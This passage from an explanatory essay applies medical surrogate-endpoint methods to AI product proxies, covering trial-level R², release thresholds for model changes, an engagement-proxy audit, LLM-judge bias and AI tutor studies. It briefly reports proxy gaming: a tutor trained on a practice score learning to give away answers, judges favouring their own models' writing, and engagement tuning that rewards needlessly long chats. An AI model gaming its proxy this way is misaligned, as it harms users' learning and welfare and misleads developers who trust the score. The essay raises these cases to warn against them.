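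1. The treatment affects the surrogate.
2. The treatment affects the true outcome.
3. The surrogate is associated with the true outcome.
4. The treatment's whole effect on the true outcome runs through the surrogate.

The last condition is *unit-level surrogacy*. If Z is the treatment, S the surrogate and T the true outcome, it requires

P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S)

This condition means that once we know a patient's surrogate value, also knowing whether the patient received the drug doesn't help us predict the outcome. The drug in the small example fails this condition because, at a surrogate value of 4, an untreated patient has an outcome of 2.0 and a treated patient has one of 1.2.

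This condition is hard to verify because it requires evidence that an effect is absent. Suppose a trial estimates the drug's remaining effect, after allowing for the surrogate, at −0.1, with a 95% interval from −0.9 to +0.7. That estimate is not significant by the usual test, but the data are also compatible with a remaining effect of −0.8, which would account for all of the drug's harm.

Randomisation doesn't remove the difficulty, since researchers measure the surrogate after treatment has begun. If a treated patient with a surrogate of 4 would have had 3 without the drug, that patient may have been sicker than an untreated patient with a surrogate of 4. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* explains that the statistical model behind Prentice's criteria leaves out factors, such as underlying sickness, that affect both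 the surrogate and the outcome. A surrogate can therefore meet the criteria without the causal link that its users need. Molenberghs (2002) also notes that the criteria match Prentice's original definition exactly only when the endpoints are binary, such as dead or alive.

The biggest practical limitation is that a surrogate's passing the test for one drug is little evidence that it will work for the next. Researchers have to measure the true outcome to check the criteria, so they no longer need a surrogate for that drug. They want one for new drugs, which may have different side effects.

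### Comparing effects across many trials

Weir and Taylor (2022), in *Informed decision‐making*, describe how researchers came to pool data from many trials. Researchers plot each trial's effect on the surrogate against its effect on the true outcome and fit a line through the points. The *trial-level R²* is the share of the variation in the outcome effects that the surrogate effects explain. If it is 1, the effect on the surrogate predicts the effect on the outcome exactly.

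One of the best results concerns chronic kidney disease, where patients may take 10 to 20 years to reach the outcomes that matter, such as dialysis. The surrogate is how fast the kidneys' filtering rate declines over three years. *Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment and reimbursement of treatments* (Taylor, Heerspink and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial-level R² of 0.97 (95% interval 0.82 to 1.00) from analyses of 66 randomised trials. The fitted line had a slope of −0.35 on a logarithmic scale, so a treatment that slows the yearly decline by 0.75 units reduces the rate of bad kidney outcomes by about 23% (e^(−0.35 × 0.75) ≈ 0.77).

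The line's intercept was −0.04, close to zero, so treatments with no effect on the decline had little effect on the final outcome either. In the small example, the intercept would be −0.8. But the fit may be close partly because the final outcome included, along with dialysis or a transplant, two laboratory signs of very poor kidney function that are closely related to the surrogate.

Schultzberg (2026) proves in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* that unit-level surrogacy can hold even when trial-level surrogacy fails completely. Suppose two schools make a change to a tutor that raises practice scores by 5 points in both and affects exam marks only through practice. In the first school, the practice problems match the exam, and each point adds 0.2 marks. In the second, they cover the wrong syllabus and use up revision time, so each point lowers the exam mark by 0.2. Unit-level surrogacy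 holds in each school, but the same gain in practice scores goes with a 1-mark gain on the exam in the first school and a 1-mark loss in the second.

The reverse can happen with study reminders. Suppose reminders make pupils practise more, which raises their practice scores, and revise more, which separately raises their exam marks, and the two gains are equal within each trial. The trial-level relationship is then perfect, but unit-level surrogacy fails, because between two pupils with the same practice score, the one who got reminders will tend to do better in the exam.

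A trial-level result applies only to treatments like those in the trials. Taylor and colleagues note that lowering LDL cholesterol predicts fewer cardiovascular deaths for statins but seems to predict them less well for fibrates, another class of cholesterol drug. Failures can also be overgeneralized. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors have wrongly applied the arrhythmia trial's result, which came from recent heart-attack patients, to people with quite different heart conditions.

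### The surrogate threshold effect

A doctor considering a new drug needs to know how much it must improve the surrogate to predict a better outcome. Suppose there are many drugs like the one in the small example. Each unit of the surrogate still adds 0.5 to the outcome, but the drugs' direct effects on the outcome vary, with an average of −0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.2. If a drug raises the surrogate by s, its predicted effect on the outcome is −0.8 + 0.5s.

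More generally, let the predicted effect be a + bs, with b above 0, and let the true effects be normally distributed around that line with standard deviation σ. The chance that a drug harms patients is then

P(harm) = Φ(−(a + bs)/σ)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. To keep this chance at or below a chosen level α, the drug's effect on the surrogate has to satisfy

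s ≥ (zσ − a)/b

The smallest s that does so is the *surrogate threshold effect*. For a 5% risk, z is 1.645, so the threshold is (1.645 × 0.2 + 0.8)/0.5, or about 2.26. The original drug raises the surrogate by only 1 and has a 93% chance of doing harm. If the direct effects vary twice as much, the threshold rises to about 2.92.

A high R² doesn't make a small improvement in the surrogate safe. If the drugs' effects on the surrogate have a standard deviation of 0.8, the trial-level R² in this example is 0.16/(0.16 + 0.04), or 0.8. Taylor and colleagues report that Germany's assessment institute and a European network both treat a correlation of at least 0.85 (an R² of about 0.72) as high. The surrogate would meet that standard, but the drug would still very probably harm patients. Gonzalez and colleagues give a stricter cut-off, an R² of at least 0.85, but there is no internationally agreed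 cut-off.

These calculations also assume that researchers know the line and the spread exactly. In practice, they estimate both from a limited number of trials and measure the new drug's effect on the surrogate with some error, so a cautious threshold would be higher. Schultzberg uses the same threshold in a rule for releasing changes to AI products.

### Levels of evidence, applied to AI

Many countries have agencies that carry out health technology assessment, which means judging whether a health system should pay for a treatment. Taylor and colleagues describe the three levels of evidence that these agencies use for surrogates, with level 1 the strongest. Typical evidence about AI proxies fits the same scale:

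| Level | Evidence about a medical surrogate | Comparable evidence about an AI proxy |
|---|---|---|
| 3: plausibility | The surrogate lies on the path from the disease to the harm | An argument that practice builds skill, or that people return to products that help them |
| 2: association across individuals | Patients with better surrogate values live longer | Pupils with higher practice scores get higher exam marks |
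| 1: association of treatment effects | Across randomised trials, treatments that improve the surrogate more also improve survival more | Across randomised product changes, larger gains in the proxy come with larger gains in the welfare measure |

A bridge assumption is about what happens when someone raises the proxy, so level 1 evidence tests it most directly. The short-term markers of flourishing that Laukkonen and colleagues propose are at level 3 until someone collects data on them. A survey showing that people who rate a chatbot highly also report better lives would reach level 2. The surrogate used for the arrhythmia drugs would also have reached level 2 before the trial.

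Much of the evidence that AI developers publish doesn't fit anywhere in the table. Schultzberg says the standard validation is to check whether an AI judge agrees with human labels, or whether benchmark scores rank models the way people do. Agreement with human labels is like showing that a blood-pressure cuff reads correctly, which is useful but doesn't show whether lowering blood pressure makes patients live longer. Ranking models correctly compares whole systems, and it is evidence about welfare only if there is reason to treat people's preferences between systems as a measure of welfare. Even evidence from many randomised product changes doesn't belong in the table if the final outcome is revenue.

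### Validated and "reasonably likely" surrogates

Gonzalez and colleagues explain that the FDA accepts "validated" surrogates for traditional approval, but that a surrogate need only be "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit for accelerated approval. Taylor and colleagues say this faster route was meant for serious conditions with a major unmet need, where waiting for final outcomes could itself do serious harm.

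Fleming and Powers count blood pressure as validated for several classes of blood-pressure drug. They consider large effects on progression-free survival, the time until a cancer grows or the patient dies, reasonably likely to predict benefit in some solid tumours. They rank prostate-specific antigen, a protein in the blood, lower, as only a correlate, when the aim is to prevent symptoms or death from prostate cancer.

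According to Gonzalez and colleagues, some follow-up trials of drugs given accelerated approval either did not confirm a survival benefit or contradicted it. Fleming and DeMets describe an early example of a conditional approval. The FDA approved the heart-failure drug flosequinan because it helped some patients to exercise more, on condition that a further trial measured deaths. That trial found that the drug raised the risk of death by 43%, and the manufacturer withdrew it.

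A trial that fails to confirm a benefit is weaker evidence against a surrogate than a trial that finds extra deaths. Gonzalez and colleagues discuss a small trial of two liver-cancer treatments in which the cancer took a median of 26 months to progress with one treatment and 6.8 months with the other, but survival didn't improve. The delay may not have extended survival, or the trial may have had too few patients to detect a gain. Gonzalez and colleagues also cite an estimate that only 23% of surrogates in cancer research have reached a trial-level R² of 0.85 or more with overall survival.

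### The surrogate index

Economists face similar delays when they study job training or schooling. In a 2019 working paper, Susan Athey, Raj Chetty, Guido Imbens and Hyunseung Kang proposed a *surrogate index*, which combines several short-term outcomes into one prediction of a long-term outcome. Researchers first use older data on both kinds of outcome to estimate how the short-term ones predict the long-term one. They then run a new experiment, measure only the short-term outcomes, and compare the average predicted long-term outcome in the treated and control groups.

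Suppose data from last year's pupils give

predicted exam mark = 10 + 1.5 × quiz score + 0.5 × hours of sleep

If a new tutor raises the average quiz score by 1 and cuts sleep by half an hour, the index predicts a gain of 1.5 − 0.25, or 1.25 marks. An index based on the quiz alone would not count the lost sleep against the tutor.

The method needs a sound experiment and two main assumptions. *Surrogacy* requires that the treatment affect the long-term outcome only through the short-term outcomes in the index, which is Prentice's last condition applied to several surrogates at once. *Comparability* requires that the short-term outcomes predict the long-term one in the same way in the old data and in the new experiment. Comparability would fail if, for example, last year's exam allowed calculators and this year's doesn't.

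For the drug in the small example, an index learned from untreated patients would predict a gain of 0.5, although the true effect is a loss of 0.3. Researchers could correct the prediction by adding a measure of the harmful route, but only if they knew the route existed.

A more accurate predictor of a clinical outcome isn't necessarily a better surrogate for it. *Artificial intelligence surrogates for treatment effect estimation with before-and-after data* (2026) considers proposals to use an AI model's predictions as the surrogate, and warns that good clinical prediction and good surrogacy require different properties. In one of its examples, a model detects the risk of heart failure from recordings of the heart's electrical activity. How it does this may be unclear, so we can't assume that a treatment that lowers the predicted risk also improves the heart.

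### Limits of the analogy

A drug's chemistry is fixed before its main trial begins, so counting irregular heartbeats doesn't change how encainide suppresses them. But training an AI system is a search for ways to raise the proxy score, which is how the tutor learned to give away answers. A surrogate threshold effect estimated from lightly trained tutors may therefore be wrong for a heavily trained one.

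Medicine does select on surrogates to some extent. Drug firms have a financial interest in compounds that improve a surrogate, and *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* discusses the philosopher Bennett Holman's view that the arrhythmia case involved massive sponsorship bias. Doctors can also use a surrogate to decide which patients get which treatment. *Evaluating Surrogates in Individualized Treatment Rules* (2025) points out that the rule with the best expected surrogate can fail to improve the true outcome or even make it worse. The paper proposes measuring how much of the true outcome patients lose when doctors follow that rule instead of the one that is best for the true outcome. This is closer to the problem with AI than a comparison of one drug with a placebo, although the rule only chooses among existing treatments.

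Death is also much less disputed than welfare. Everyone could agree on which patients in the arrhythmia trial had died, but flosequinan was harder to judge because it helped some people to be more active and also shortened lives. A very ill patient might reasonably have accepted that trade. Most AI products involve such trade-offs, so a developer needs a separate trial-level analysis for each welfare measure, because a proxy that predicts effects on exam marks may not predict effects on sleep.

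## Running the test on changes to an AI product

AI companies can collect evidence from many trials much faster than medical researchers can, because they change their products often and test many of the changes on users. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes how a developer improved a line of chat models already in use, reports an A/B test for every model update. In an A/B test, a random group of users gets the new version and a control group keeps the current one. If the developer also records how each change affects the proxy, every test adds one point to a trial-level plot like those researchers draw for drugs.

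Schultzberg, a researcher at Spotify, sets out a procedure for using such points to decide about the next change:

1. Collect past changes of one kind, with the estimated effect of each on the proxy and on the outcome.
2. Remove the part of the variation that is only measurement noise.
3. Estimate how well effects on the proxy predict effects on the outcome.
4. Measure the new change's effect on the proxy alone. Release the change if the risk that it does no good is low enough, reject it if the chance that it does some good is low enough, and otherwise run an A/B test.

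His main example is a customer-support agent built on a language model. The proxy is the share of test tickets that a judge marks as correctly resolved. The outcome is the share of real tickets that the agent resolves without handing the customer to a human or hearing from them again within seven days. The numbers are illustrative and don't describe a Spotify product. The outcome isn't quite welfare, since a firm can easily mistake a customer who has given up for one whose problem is solved. But the procedure works the same way for any outcome a trial can measure, including a welfare measure.

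### Removing noise from the record

In the example, the firm has records of 200 past changes. It doesn't know their true effects, only estimates. The proxy test covers a limited number of tickets and each A/B test a limited number of customers, so chance adds to the variation between changes:

| | Effects on the proxy | Effects on the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the true effects | 4 | 0.09 |
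| Variance added by noise | 1 | 0.09 |
| Variance in the firm's records | 5 | 0.18 |

The covariance, which measures how far the two kinds of effect rise and fall together, is about 0.465 with or without the noise, because the errors in the two estimates are unrelated. R² is the squared covariance divided by the product of the two variances:

From the raw records: 0.465² / (5 × 0.18) = 0.24

With the noise removed: 0.465² / (4 × 0.09) = 0.60

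A firm that skipped the correction might throw away a fairly good proxy. To make the correction, the firm subtracts the average squared standard error from each variance, using the standard errors it already has from its own tests. Schultzberg checked this in simulations with 200 changes, a true R² of 0.5 and as much noise as signal. The raw R² was 0.37 too low on average, and the corrected R² was 0.03 too high. Individual corrected estimates were still typically off by about 0.17.

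The correction can also make a proxy look better than it is. It assumes that errors in the proxy and the outcome are unrelated, which is probably false when a firm computes both from the same sessions. In Schultzberg's simulations, a true R² of 0.6 came out at 0.86 on average when the errors correlated at 0.3, and at 0.98 when they correlated at 0.5. Tests of welfare are at risk because it is convenient to ask the same users about the product and about their lives, and someone in a good mood that day will tend to score both higher. A firm can avoid this by collecting product ratings from one random set of users and answers about well-being from another.

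Records can also mislead if the firm ran A/B tests only on changes that had already looked good on the proxy. The tested changes are then so alike that the subtraction can remove more variation than there is. Schultzberg gives a case where a true R² of 0.6 is estimated as 1. The firm can correct the estimate only if it knows or can reconstruct its screening rule.

### The release rule

Suppose a new change raises the proxy by x, in a test with standard error e. Let m_S and m_Y be the average effects of past changes on the proxy and the outcome, V_S and V_Y the corrected variances, and C the covariance. The predicted effect on the outcome is m_Y + b(x − m_S), where

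b = C/(V_S + e²)

and the true effect varies around this prediction with standard deviation

σ = √(V_Y − C²/(V_S + e²))

If the effects are normally distributed, the risk that the change does no good is at most α when

x ≥ m_S + (zσ − m_Y)/b

Here z depends on α as it did for drugs, and is 1.282 for a 10% risk. The right-hand side is the surrogate threshold effect, with an allowance for noise in the new measurement.

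For the support agent, m_S is 0.5 points, m_Y is 0.05 and e is 1, so b is 0.465/5, or 0.093, and σ is about 0.216. The threshold is

0.5 + (1.282 × 0.216 − 0.05)/0.093 = 2.94

The firm therefore releases a change without a trial if it raises the proxy by at least 2.94 points, and by the mirror-image rule it rejects a change that lowers the proxy by 3.02 points or more. It releases 14% of changes and rejects 6%, so four in five still go to an A/B test. A stronger link between proxy and outcome would save more tests:

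| True R² | Release threshold at 10% risk | Released without a trial | Rejected without a trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4.84 points | 2.6% | 0.4% |
| 0.6 | 2.94 points | 13.7% | 5.8% |
| 0.9 | 1.85 points | 27.3% | 16.0% |

A more precise proxy test also helps. Halving e lowers the threshold to 2.36, and doubling e raises it to 5.18. A longer record of past changes can't make up for a noisy measurement of the new change.

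The rule limits how often a released change does no good, but it doesn't distinguish a useless change from a very harmful one. A firm that has stated the smallest benefit it cares about can add that amount to zσ. If the support team wanted at least 0.1 points of extra resolution, the threshold would be 4.02.

The 10% risk applies to a change exactly at the threshold. Changes well above it are safer, and across all the firm's releases the risk is about 5%. But teams that keep revising a change and stop as soon as it passes will mostly release changes close to the threshold, where the risk is higher. The rule also assumes that the new change is the same kind of change as the old ones, so records of hand-written prompt revisions are poor evidence about an agent trained directly on the judge's score.

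The firm also has to estimate the threshold from a limited record. Schultzberg simulated this with a target risk of 5%. The fitted rule exceeded the target in 20% of simulated records of 100 changes and in 6% of records of 400. The highest risk was 16.8%. Once a firm starts releasing changes without trials, it also stops learning how those changes turned out.

### When the judge is a model

The judge in the support example could be a person, but firms increasingly use a language model. If the model makes mistakes at the same rate on both versions of the agent, they have little effect on the test. Suppose it passes 90% of good replies and 5% of bad ones. Every measured effect is then 15% smaller than the true effect, so a gain of 2.0 points looks like 1.7, and R² stays the same.

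Real trouble starts when the judge is less accurate on one version than on the other. Suppose the old agent answers 63% of tickets well and the new one 65%, but the new agent writes in a style that makes the judge miss a few more of its good replies, so that it passes only 87% of them:

Old agent: 0.90 × 63 + 0.05 × 37 = 58.55% passed

New agent: 0.87 × 65 + 0.05 × 35 = 58.30% passed

A true gain of 2.0 points now looks like a loss of 0.25. Testing on more tickets would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't remove the bias. If the firm knew only that the judge's accuracy on the two versions differed by at most 3 points, a measured effect of −0.25 could reflect a true effect anywhere from −3.8 to +3.2.

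The same mechanism can make a bad change look good. Schultzberg points to evidence that language models favour their own writing, so a firm that switches its product to the model it also uses as the judge might measure a gain that no customer would notice. To correct for this, the firm can have people label a sample of replies from both versions, then estimate the judge's accuracy on each and adjust for the difference. It needs both samples because the old version's replies alone can't reveal the problem.

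### Why unlike changes should not go in one pool

Pooling different kinds of change can make a proxy look more useful than it is, and a firm with few records of each kind will be tempted to do it. Schultzberg illustrates the problem with two hypothetical kinds. Suppose prompt revisions lower both the proxy and the outcome by 3 points on average, while model swaps raise both by 3. Within each kind, effects have a variance of 1 and the proxy doesn't predict the outcome. The pooled data still have an R² of 0.81, because both measures are higher for model swaps than for prompt revisions. The firm already knew which changes were which, and the proxy can't help it choose between two prompts.

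In a more realistic simulation, R² was 0.72 for one kind of change, 0.02 for the other, and 0.27 for the two pooled, which describes neither kind. When Schultzberg applied the pooled rule to the weaker kind with a target risk of 5%, it released nearly 10% of those changes, and 10.6% of the released ones did no good. The correct threshold for that kind was 13.5 points, which would have sent nearly all of them to a trial. He regards benchmark rankings as the extreme case, because they compare models of very different ability and developers then use the benchmark to judge small changes to a single product.

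Schultzberg also ran the procedure on public data. The media site Upworthy used to show different headlines for the same article to random groups of readers, and its archive holds 32,487 of these experiments. He took 183 headline changes from the part of the archive set aside for exploration. GPT-4o-mini rated each headline from 0 to 100 for how clearly it described what readers would get, and the outcome was the share of readers who clicked.

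The corrected R² was 0.023. Noise can't explain such a low figure, because the estimates of both effects were fairly precise and the raw R² should have been about 68% of the true one. The release threshold was 134 points, but the largest possible change is 100, so every headline change went to an A/B test, which is right for a proxy with no demonstrated link to the outcome. The analysis pools ten kinds of headline change, but each kind had only 9 to 27 examples, and none showed a clear relationship on its own.

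This test doesn't measure readers' welfare. A clear headline may help readers skip an article they wouldn't enjoy, which reduces the site's clicks. The low R² means that clarity is a poor predictor of clicks, but it doesn't establish which of the two better tracks what is good for readers.

### Meta's audit

A larger test on a working product comes from Meta. Li, Nath and colleagues (2026), in *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, checked whether a score computed before an A/B test could predict the result for a chat assistant. They treat the proxy as a chain with three links, each of which can break:

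- *From label to outcome.* The behaviour that the scoring model learns to predict has to represent what the A/B test measures. Here the scoring model, which they call an engagement classifier, predicted whether a user would come back within six hours, while the A/B tests measured the change in engagement over seven days.
- *From scorer to behaviour.* The classifier has to respond to real differences between candidate assistants, including behaviour that never occurred in the logs it learned from.
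- *From test set to experiment.* The set of test conversations, and the way the team combines and rescales the scores, have to preserve the differences that appear with real users.

The order matters because rescaling can't fix a classifier that learned the wrong thing. Li and colleagues tested the chain as a whole and say they did not validate the first two links separately.

The audit covers 489 comparisons between a candidate and its control, from 27 experiments. The team used some of the earlier comparisons to build the proxy, so the main test uses only the last 113, from eight experiments run after the formula was final. The formula combines the classifier's score with three other facts about the candidate that were available in advance. It predicts a direction, up or down, only when resampling the test conversations rarely changes that direction.

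On those 113 comparisons, the formula predicted 75 effects. The A/B tests found 68 clear effects, and 58 of the predictions matched one. The formula's F1, a score that penalises both false alarms and missed effects, was therefore 2 × 58/(75 + 68), or 81.1%. The classifier's score alone had an F1 of 34.3% and pointed in the wrong direction 31 times, which the formula never did.

Most of that difference comes from one of the three extra facts, whether the candidate belongs to a higher or lower capability tier than its control. In the 35 comparisons across tiers, the classifier alone was right once and wrong 31 times, while the formula was right in all 33 calls it made. In the 78 comparisons within a tier, F1 was 66.7% for the formula and 63.0% for the classifier. When the team resampled whole experiments, the formula's gain within a tier ranged from zero to 11 points. Meta uses the proxy to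 choose which training checkpoints and system prompts to A/B test, and both choices are mostly within a tier. The headline figure therefore illustrates why Schultzberg wants separate estimates for separate kinds of change.

The team computed every prediction before the relevant experiment, which is a strength. But they chose the analysis, including the split by tier, after they knew the outcomes. There were also only eight experiments, and the comparisons overlap because several candidates in one experiment can share a control group.

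Li and colleagues write in their ethics section that the "optimization target is not user welfare", which is the most important statement in the study for a bridge assumption. They explain that people may return within six hours because the assistant helped them or because it didn't, and that the label can't separate the two. They add that a system tuned towards engagement can reward needlessly long conversations, and they want the proxy to inform human review and never to decide a launch.

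A bridge assumption also requires that seven-day engagement tracks the user's welfare, and the audit has no data on whether it does. A proxy that predicts engagement well helps the firm find changes that are good for people if engagement tracks welfare, but helps it find harmful changes faster if it doesn't.

### What usage logs leave out

Running hundreds of A/B tests is expensive, and firms already have enormous logs of who used which model and what happened next. Jin and Syrgkanis (2026) explain in *The Partial Testimony of Logs* why firms can't use those logs to determine which model is better for users. People choose their model, and whatever drives that choice may also affect the outcome.

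Suppose pupils can pick tutor A or tutor B, that half of them are confident and half are struggling, and that B is 5 marks better for everybody (all made-up numbers):

| | Mark with A | Mark with B | Share who choose B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident pupils | 80 | 85 | 20% |
| Struggling pupils | 40 | 45 | 80% |

In the logs, A's users average 72 marks and B's users average 53, so B, the better tutor, appears to be 19 marks worse. Data from ten times as many pupils would show the same gap with a smaller margin of error. The firm could compare similar pupils if it had recorded who was struggling, but often nobody has recorded what determined the choice of tutor.

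Jin and Syrgkanis prove that a firm can get the right answer from two other sources. In a small randomised experiment, chance decides which model each person gets, so the results show how good a given output is in a given situation. The firm then replays every candidate model on stored situations to see what each would have produced. If r(x, m) is the average result of output m in situation x, the value of model a in that situation is

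q(x, a) = average of r(x, m) over the outputs m that a produces in x

This proof does not use the logs. They can only make the estimates more precise afterwards, and how much they help depends on the size of the experiment. In one benchmark, an AI judge scored news summaries from 20 models, and the researchers simulated both the logs and the experiment. They measured the loss, on a scale from 0 to 1, from recommending a model other than the best. With 20 randomised results and 2,000 logged ones, the best method that used the logs had an average loss of 0.0128, compared with 0.0170 for the experiment alone. With 200 randomised results, the experiment alone did slightly better, at 0.0121.

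The proof requires that a person's hidden circumstances affect the model's output only through the recorded situation. This assumption is reasonable for a single request, such as summarising an article. It fails in a long conversation, because what a struggling pupil types next depends on the struggle, and the tutor's later replies depend on what the pupil types. The proof also assumes that the choice of model affects the result only through the output being scored, but effects on learning, sleep or loneliness build up over many conversations. So replay may work well for comparing summaries, but it can't replace a trial in which people use one version of a tutor or companion for weeks.

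Logs record clicks, messages and returns. Even without selection bias, they wouldn't measure users' welfare unless someone had also asked the users or examined them.

### The cost of a test against welfare

A brief search found no published study that estimates, across many changes to an AI product, whether effects on a proxy predict effects on a welfare measure. Firms' existing records are unlikely to fill the gap. In *CharacterFlywheel*, for example, the main measures of success in each A/B test are how many users engage and how much. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) reports satisfaction questionnaires as well as watch time and retention, and all of them improved in a seven-day test on a short-video platform. But this was a test of one new system, which its developers had trained on questionnaire answers, so the questionnaire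 was part of the proxy and not an independent check on it.

The closest thing to such a study is *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), which randomly assigned 9,386 people to a control group or to one of five alternative ranking algorithms. For six months, a browser extension changed which posts they saw on three social platforms. The researchers found a small fall in hostility between supporters of the two American parties, more reports of negative experiences, and no detectable effect on well-being. Five algorithms are far too few for a trial-level analysis, because a correlation across five points has to exceed about 0.88 to be statistically significant. The trial also produced no detectable effects on well-being for a proxy to predict.

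How large would a proper test have to be? The answer below is a rough calculation from the standard sample-size formula, and none of these papers gives it. Suppose the welfare measure is life satisfaction and the firm wants to detect an effect of 0.05 standard deviations. On a scale from 0 to 10 where people's answers have a standard deviation of 2, that is a tenth of a point. For an 80% chance of detecting it with the usual 5% test, each arm needs

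n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.05² ≈ 6,300 people

Testing fifty changes, each with its own control group, would take about 630,000 people. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2024), the Center for Human-Compatible AI's call for entries, estimated that recruiting and paying enough people to test one algorithm would cost about $50,000. If that covered a sixth of the eventual sample, the cost was roughly $32 a person, and 630,000 people would cost about $20 million. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because the $50,000 and the sample size come from different stages of the project.

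Several designs would cost less. The table uses the same formula, and takes from Krueger and Schkade's study the correlation of 0.59 between life-satisfaction answers two weeks apart:

| Design | People per arm | Total for 50 changes |
|---|---|---|
| One survey after the change | 6,300 | 630,000 |
| One survey before and one after | 4,100 | 410,000 |
| One survey before and four after | 2,200 | 220,000 |
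| One survey after, five changes sharing a control group | 6,300 | 380,000 |
| One survey after, looking for effects of 0.1 | 1,600 | 160,000 |
| One survey after, looking for effects of 0.2 | 390 | 39,000 |

Surveying the same people repeatedly reduces the number of participants a trial needs, because each person's earlier answer accounts for part of the later one. According to the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *Dependent Variables*, the organisers of the social-media trial planned to survey people at the start, after two months and after four, and to put one to three questions in the feed in between. The trial's effect on party hostility was only 0.03 standard deviations, which a single survey of 9,386 people would be unlikely to distinguish from chance, so the earlier answers probably helped. The reduction in participants will be smaller over longer periods, because answers further apart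 tend to correlate less.

If five changes share a control group that happens to be unusually happy, all five will look worse than they are, and the analysis has to allow for that. Firms can also need fewer users by running many tests on the same people at once, but Li and colleagues note that this works only when the changes affect separate parts of the product. A change to an AI tutor's hints and a change to its reminders might be separate on the screen and still both affect how much a pupil sleeps.

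The last two rows of the table depend on finding larger effects. A firm is more likely to find them with a measure close to the product's purpose, such as students' scores on an exam they take without the AI tutor's help. It can also test bold changes, such as by comparing a tutor that never gives answers with one that always does. But a relationship that holds for bold changes may not hold for weekly adjustments, which are a different kind of change.

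A trial-level analysis can also use trials that are too small to detect an effect individually. Since the firm can subtract the noise, it could test 200 changes with 800 people per arm, or 320,000 people in total. If the true effects on welfare vary between changes with a standard deviation of 0.05, half the variance in the estimated welfare effects would be noise, as it was for outcomes in the support example. This would probably be a better use of people than 50 precise trials, because with only 50 changes, a true R² of 0.6 could easily be estimated as anything from 0.40 to 0.75, even without noise.

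Smaller effects require larger trials. If the effects had a standard deviation of 0.02, the same 200 trials would need 5,000 people per arm, or two million in total. The effects of minor changes may well be this small, given that five deliberately different feeds had no detectable effect on well-being in six months. If a class of changes barely affects people's lives, no test can show that the proxy predicts those effects, and a firm has no grounds for advertising a higher proxy score as a benefit to its users.

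The cheapest option for a large firm is to add a short survey to the A/B tests it already runs, which avoids recruiting participants. The sample size is then limited by how many people answer. At a response rate of 5%, getting 630,000 answers requires 12.6 million invitations, which is feasible only for the biggest products. A survey inside the app also misses everyone who has stopped using it, so the firm would have to contact the people who left, in both test groups, and ask them the same questions.

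## Tutoring and health care as test cases

The assumption is easier to test in schools and clinics, because they already record outcomes that an AI firm doesn't control, such as exam marks and whether patients recover. Researchers there have usually compared one to three systems with a control group. They would need far more systems to estimate a trial-level correlation, but even with so few they can detect a proxy and a welfare measure moving in opposite directions.

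### Practice scores and exam marks

The tutor that leaked solutions in Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues' experiment was teaching a simulated student. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, tested two AI tutors on nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. The students, in ninth to eleventh grade, attended four 90-minute sessions, according to Axios' *Findings from new AI tutor study could shape Bay Area classrooms* (2024). One group practised with textbooks. A second used GPT Base, an ordinary chat window running the language model GPT-4. The third used GPT Tutor, the same model instructed to guide students step by step without giving away the answer. All three groups then took an exam without AI.

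| Group | Practice score, compared with the textbook group | Exam mark, compared with the textbook group |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor | 127% higher | No detectable difference |

Higher practice scores did not bring more learning with either tutor. Students who practised with GPT Base did worse on the exam. GPT Tutor more than doubled students' practice scores, but KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that they "did no better" on the exam than students who had practised on their own.

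The textbook group was essential for showing that practice scores can be a poor proxy for learning. Students using GPT Tutor scored about 53% higher in practice than those using GPT Base (2.27/1.48) and about 20% higher on the exam (1/0.83). A firm that compared only its two tutors would have concluded that practice scores track learning quite well. They did for this one change, adding guardrails to an existing tutor, but they did not when students who had no tutor were given one.

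Bastani and colleagues think that students used GPT Base as a "crutch". Knowledge at Wharton's *Without guardrails generative AI can harm education* explains that these students depended on the software to solve the problems and didn't learn the concepts deeply enough for the exam. GPT Tutor gave hints instead of answers, but hints can still spare students some of the thinking, which may be why practice scores rose so much and exam marks didn't.

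Six hours with one model in one subject is too little evidence to show what AI tutors do in general, and other results are more favourable. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* (2024) compared maths help written by ChatGPT with help written by human tutors and with no help. The learning gain was 17% with ChatGPT's help and 1.85% with none. ChatGPT's hints also did better than the human ones in all four areas of maths, but those differences could have been due to chance. The study had 274 participants across twelve combinations of help type and maths area, or about 23 in each.

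These results are consistent with Bastani's. Here ChatGPT wrote teaching material, whereas students could ask GPT Base to do the problem for them. The control group here also got no help, which made it easier to outperform than Bastani's control group, which had textbooks. The proxy is different too, because a developer who chose between sets of hints by measured learning gain would be using something much closer to the exam than to the practice score.

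Developers also choose models by their benchmark scores, but higher scores may not lead to more learning. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education* (2026), a meta-analysis, found no significant difference in learning effects between versions of ChatGPT, although ChatGPT-4 beats ChatGPT-3.5 on reasoning benchmarks. One suggested reason is that the learning tasks rarely needed more than the older model could do. The comparison is weak because studies of different versions also differ in their students, subjects and tests, which could easily hide a modest advantage.

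Microsoft's *Learning outcomes with GenAI in the classroom* (2025) reviews studies in which students depended too much on chatbots and remembered less, and others in which general-purpose tools without guardrails harmed critical thinking. Microsoft sells AI tools to schools, so it has little reason to exaggerate these harms.

### Medical advice and the person who asks for it

The tutoring proxy measured the student and the AI together, but tests of medical chatbots often measure the AI alone. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) examined whether a chatbot's score when tested alone predicts what happens when an ordinary person uses it.

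Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about someone who falls ill at home and agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the medical conditions relevant to each scenario. The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 adults in the UK to four groups. Three groups worked through scenarios with a chatbot (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, which for most was a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's.

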